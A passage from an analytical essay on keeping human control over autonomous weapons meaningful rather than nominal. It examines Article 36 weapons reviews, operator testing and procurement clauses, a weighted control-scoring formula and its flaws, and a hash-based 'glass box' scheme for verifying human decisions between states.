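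Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests if its results are unclear. This order would be too lenient for weapons, because an operator with only nominal control can clearly pass a checklist. For example, he may have attended the briefing and have a working stop button, so no further tests would follow.

One successful test isn't enough, because behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool when it was introduced but later drifted back to their earlier habits. A targeting cell might drift the other way, from checking carefully to approving everything, and a test in its first month would then overstate its control.

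### Weapons reviews

The main legal check on a new weapon takes place before any operator uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and has no duty to publish the result.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), describes several gaps in Article 36. The article binds only parties to the Protocol, and it does not define "new" or "weapon, means or method of warfare". It is therefore unclear whether a munition whose software changes every month counts as new after each change. A decision-support system may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare, in which case Article 36 does not require anyone to review the software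 that produces the man's list.

Little is known about how governments review these systems. Ukraine runs an online market where military units can choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works. Ukraine has good reasons for secrecy during a war, but outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers ever reject anything. The same problem arises with an individual operator's approvals.

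A review also doesn't establish whether human control will be more than nominal. Reviewers can conclude that a munition is lawful if a trained operator supervises it over open water, without establishing that the navy has enough trained operators. They could partly address this by demanding the results of planted-error tests and attaching conditions, such as a maximum number of targets per hour. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, notes that the technical assessments are expensive and sees this as a reason for states to share information. Smaller states would gain most, since they often buy weapons that they can't afford to test thoroughly.

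### Trials, contracts and records

The 2023 American directive requires "realistic" developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons. A realistic test of human control has to include the crew. A trial with a rested team, a perfect data link and six targets reveals very little about how a tired team would handle 600 targets with a jammed link. Britain's AI Model Arena, a pilot scheme launched in November 2025, compares AI models against defence benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The comparison is useful for choosing software, but a model can score well and still present its results in a way that no operator can check.

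Trials also give weaker assurance than they seem to. If a weapon examines 300 civilian vehicles and mistakes none for a target, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. In the earlier calculation for a six-hour search of 100 km², a 1% error rate produced eight expected false matches. The 1% limit also may not hold in conditions that differ from those of the trial.

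Goussac and Boulanin want armies to settle such matters before they buy, by writing requirements that are explicit, testable and suitable for a contract. For example, a clause could require trained reviewers, working at the planned speed, to catch at least 90% of planted errors while rejecting no more than 5% of correct nominations (the figures are illustrative). "The interface shall support human control" meets none of the three criteria. The army also needs its own experts or outside evaluators to test the supplier's claims independently, because the supplier has an interest in a passing result.

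Fast procurement makes it harder to tell effective control from nominal control. The American Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain now allows digital programmes at most three years, and prefers to field a basic version early and improve it in use. This is sensible for software, but each update may change which mistakes the system makes, so an operator's experience with the old version can mislead him about the new one. A contract could require the supplier to pay for a new test with operators after every major update.

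Training needs similar checks, since a certificate of attendance does not show that a reviewer is competent. Courses should include cases that the machine is known to have got wrong. Reviewers should practise regularly without the machine, and examiners can record how many planted errors they find unaided. If that number falls from year to year, the reviewers are losing the skill that their approval is supposed to depend on.

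Most of these checks depend on records of each engagement. The record should include what the sensors detected, what the operator saw, when he acted, and whether the weapon worked as commanded. States dropped traceability from the Geneva text, but any army can still keep such records. Someone outside the unit has to read them, or they will be useful only after a scandal. Fear of prosecution is an obstacle, but many air forces reduce a similar fear by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones, which makes pilots more willing to report mistakes.

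### Adding up a score

With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them into one number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, do this for cyber weapons that select their own targets. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that deploys it understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. They multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The pass mark depends on the target:

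pass mark = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the pass mark is 0.875. They call the weights and these parameters illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

Both weapons in this table would pass. The one with weak override is the paper's own example. The other, which gives nobody time to act, is an added example scored with the paper's weights.

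| | Weight | Weak override | No time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Time | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **0.88** | **0.90** |

A time score of 0 means that the weapon's action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can observe it. The abort button works perfectly, but no one has a reason to press it until the action can no longer be stopped. This weapon still gets a higher total score than the one with weak override, because time counts for only a tenth of the total.

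Nayak and colleagues recognise the problem and say that evaluators must also check each component separately. They also had three instances of a language model score the same weapons independently. Only one system, a hypothetical one, had passed in the paper's own scoring, with 0.91. All three instances scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, which meant it failed. If a different rater can reverse the verdict, a score with two decimal places is less objective than it looks.

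The formula also gives an odd result for wholly civilian targets. The pass mark rises to 0.98, but a perfectly controlled weapon would still pass, even though attacking a hospital that is used only as a hospital is illegal however good the control. The paper says that passing does not certify compliance, but an official who wants to approve a weapon may quote the number without that warning.

Separate minimums for each component would be safer than a weighted sum. They can't be the same for every weapon, because some uses, such as the torpedo in an empty sea, may need no override. Officials should set the minimums for a particular use before they see the weapon's scores. A weighted sum could still help an army track one weapon over several years, as long as nobody uses it as the pass mark.

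### Verification between states

A government can order its own army to produce records and submit to tests, but it cannot order a rival's army to do so, and the rival's drones may have an autonomous mode that no inspector can see. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no such option, and think states would find the attempt far too intrusive. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, but very few military powers would accept one.

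They therefore propose checking the human decision after an attack. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data he sees, a view of his hands on the controls, his commands, and codes that identify him and his commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A sealed device with a publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct the record.
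3. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the command. A second box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the hash from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes.
5. If someone alleges an illegal autonomous strike, the state produces its record, and the organisation checks that it matches the stored hash.

A matching record would prove that nobody had changed it since the strike. The times on the two boxes would show that a command from a registered console came before the shot, and that the console and the weapon were in contact. A state that had obeyed the rule could use the record to refute a false accusation. If an accused state refused to produce a record, or produced one that did not match, the other states would have good grounds for suspicion, but not proof that the weapon had acted alone.

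Secrecy is less of an obstacle because the organisation holds only hashes until there is an accusation. The times alone would still reveal when and how often a state used its weapons, so Gubrud and Altmann are slightly too optimistic in saying that a stolen database would reveal nothing useful. After an accusation, the state may want to release the operator's commands but hide the quality of its sensors. It can do this only if the device hashed each part of the record separately, because checking a hash of the whole record requires the whole record.

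Forgery is a more serious problem. A hash can show that a record has not changed since the console made it, but not that the record was true. A state could program the console to issue commands by itself and have a soldier press a key that does nothing in front of the camera, or the soldier could use a colleague's identification code. A state that planned to cheat on a large scale could leave some weapons unregistered or fit some with a second control system that bypasses the box. These tricks would require accomplices and preparation, so the scheme would probably work better against an army that falsifies its account after a bad strike than against one that planned the deception for years.

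The recorded click may also reflect only nominal control. The man with the list would leave a perfect record, showing his code, his hands and a command before every strike. But the record would also include what was on his screen, so an investigator who obtained it could see that he had only a location, a score and 20 seconds to decide. The proposal is therefore more useful for detecting nominal control than a simple log of approvals, provided that the state has to release the data the operator saw as well as proof that he pressed the key.

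Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for a treaty under which a person selects every target. The commander would need enough information to judge the attack without relying on machine assessment or preprocessing of raw data. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude almost any modern radar display. The treaty would also forbid a loitering munition that searches a small area for one kind of radar, however carefully an officer had set its limits. Under a treaty that allows control before launch, the same technique could be used to seal the mission order, including the target profile, area, duration and latest images. Investigators could then check whether the officer had set those limits before the attack or invented them afterwards.

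Two boxes and regular inspections may be affordable for a few hundred large drones, but much less so for thousands of cheap ones that an army expects to lose. Gubrud and Altmann also argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. This still seems right for large swarms that attack warships, but it is less convincing for a small drone whose software lets it finish an attack after jamming cuts the link. Ukraine already uses this feature, and a team could test it in a field.

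### Confidence without proof

States can also reassure one another in easier ways, such as publishing how they conduct weapons reviews, inviting foreign officers to watch trials, or releasing the requirements they set for suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin describe legal reviews as confidence-building measures for this reason. Such openness can reveal that a state has no serious procedure, but a state with an excellent one could still ignore it in secret.

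Voluntary measures also depend on the cooperation of the states that others worry about most. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the declaration of a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. Independent monitors might fill some of the gap, as Landmine Monitor does for mines. However, a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or the software selected the target.

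Opponents of a treaty can reasonably question the value of a rule if nobody can verify compliance with it. Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect and blinding lasers, though none of these bans has compliance measures. But armies have much more use for autonomous weapons than for any of those banned weapons, and may suspect their enemies of already using autonomous weapons in secret.

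A rule can change behaviour even without inspectors. A government that means to comply will write the rule into its manuals and contracts, and its lawyers can then block purchases that would break it. Engineers and soldiers who see violations can cite a specific rule when they report them. Few people think armies would behave just as well without the rule on proportionality, even though nobody inspects commanders' proportionality judgements during a war.

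In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann go further by claiming that records, inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating not worth the risk. That depends on how much a cheater stands to gain. If a state secretly let its drones attack individual soldiers, its rivals would suffer but probably not lose a war because of it, so they could accept a ban with imperfect verification. If a hidden setting let a swarm destroy an enemy's air defences in one night, the enemy would want much better proof of compliance. Gubrud and Altmann allow for this in their 2013 paper, where they consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets but expect strategic weapons to need stronger ones.

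The wording of a rule also affects whether investigators can tell if a state complied. If the rule requires a person to see an image of each target and have at least a minute to decide, a genuine record could show whether that happened. Investigators might be unable to judge compliance even from a complete record if the rule requires only "context-appropriate" control.
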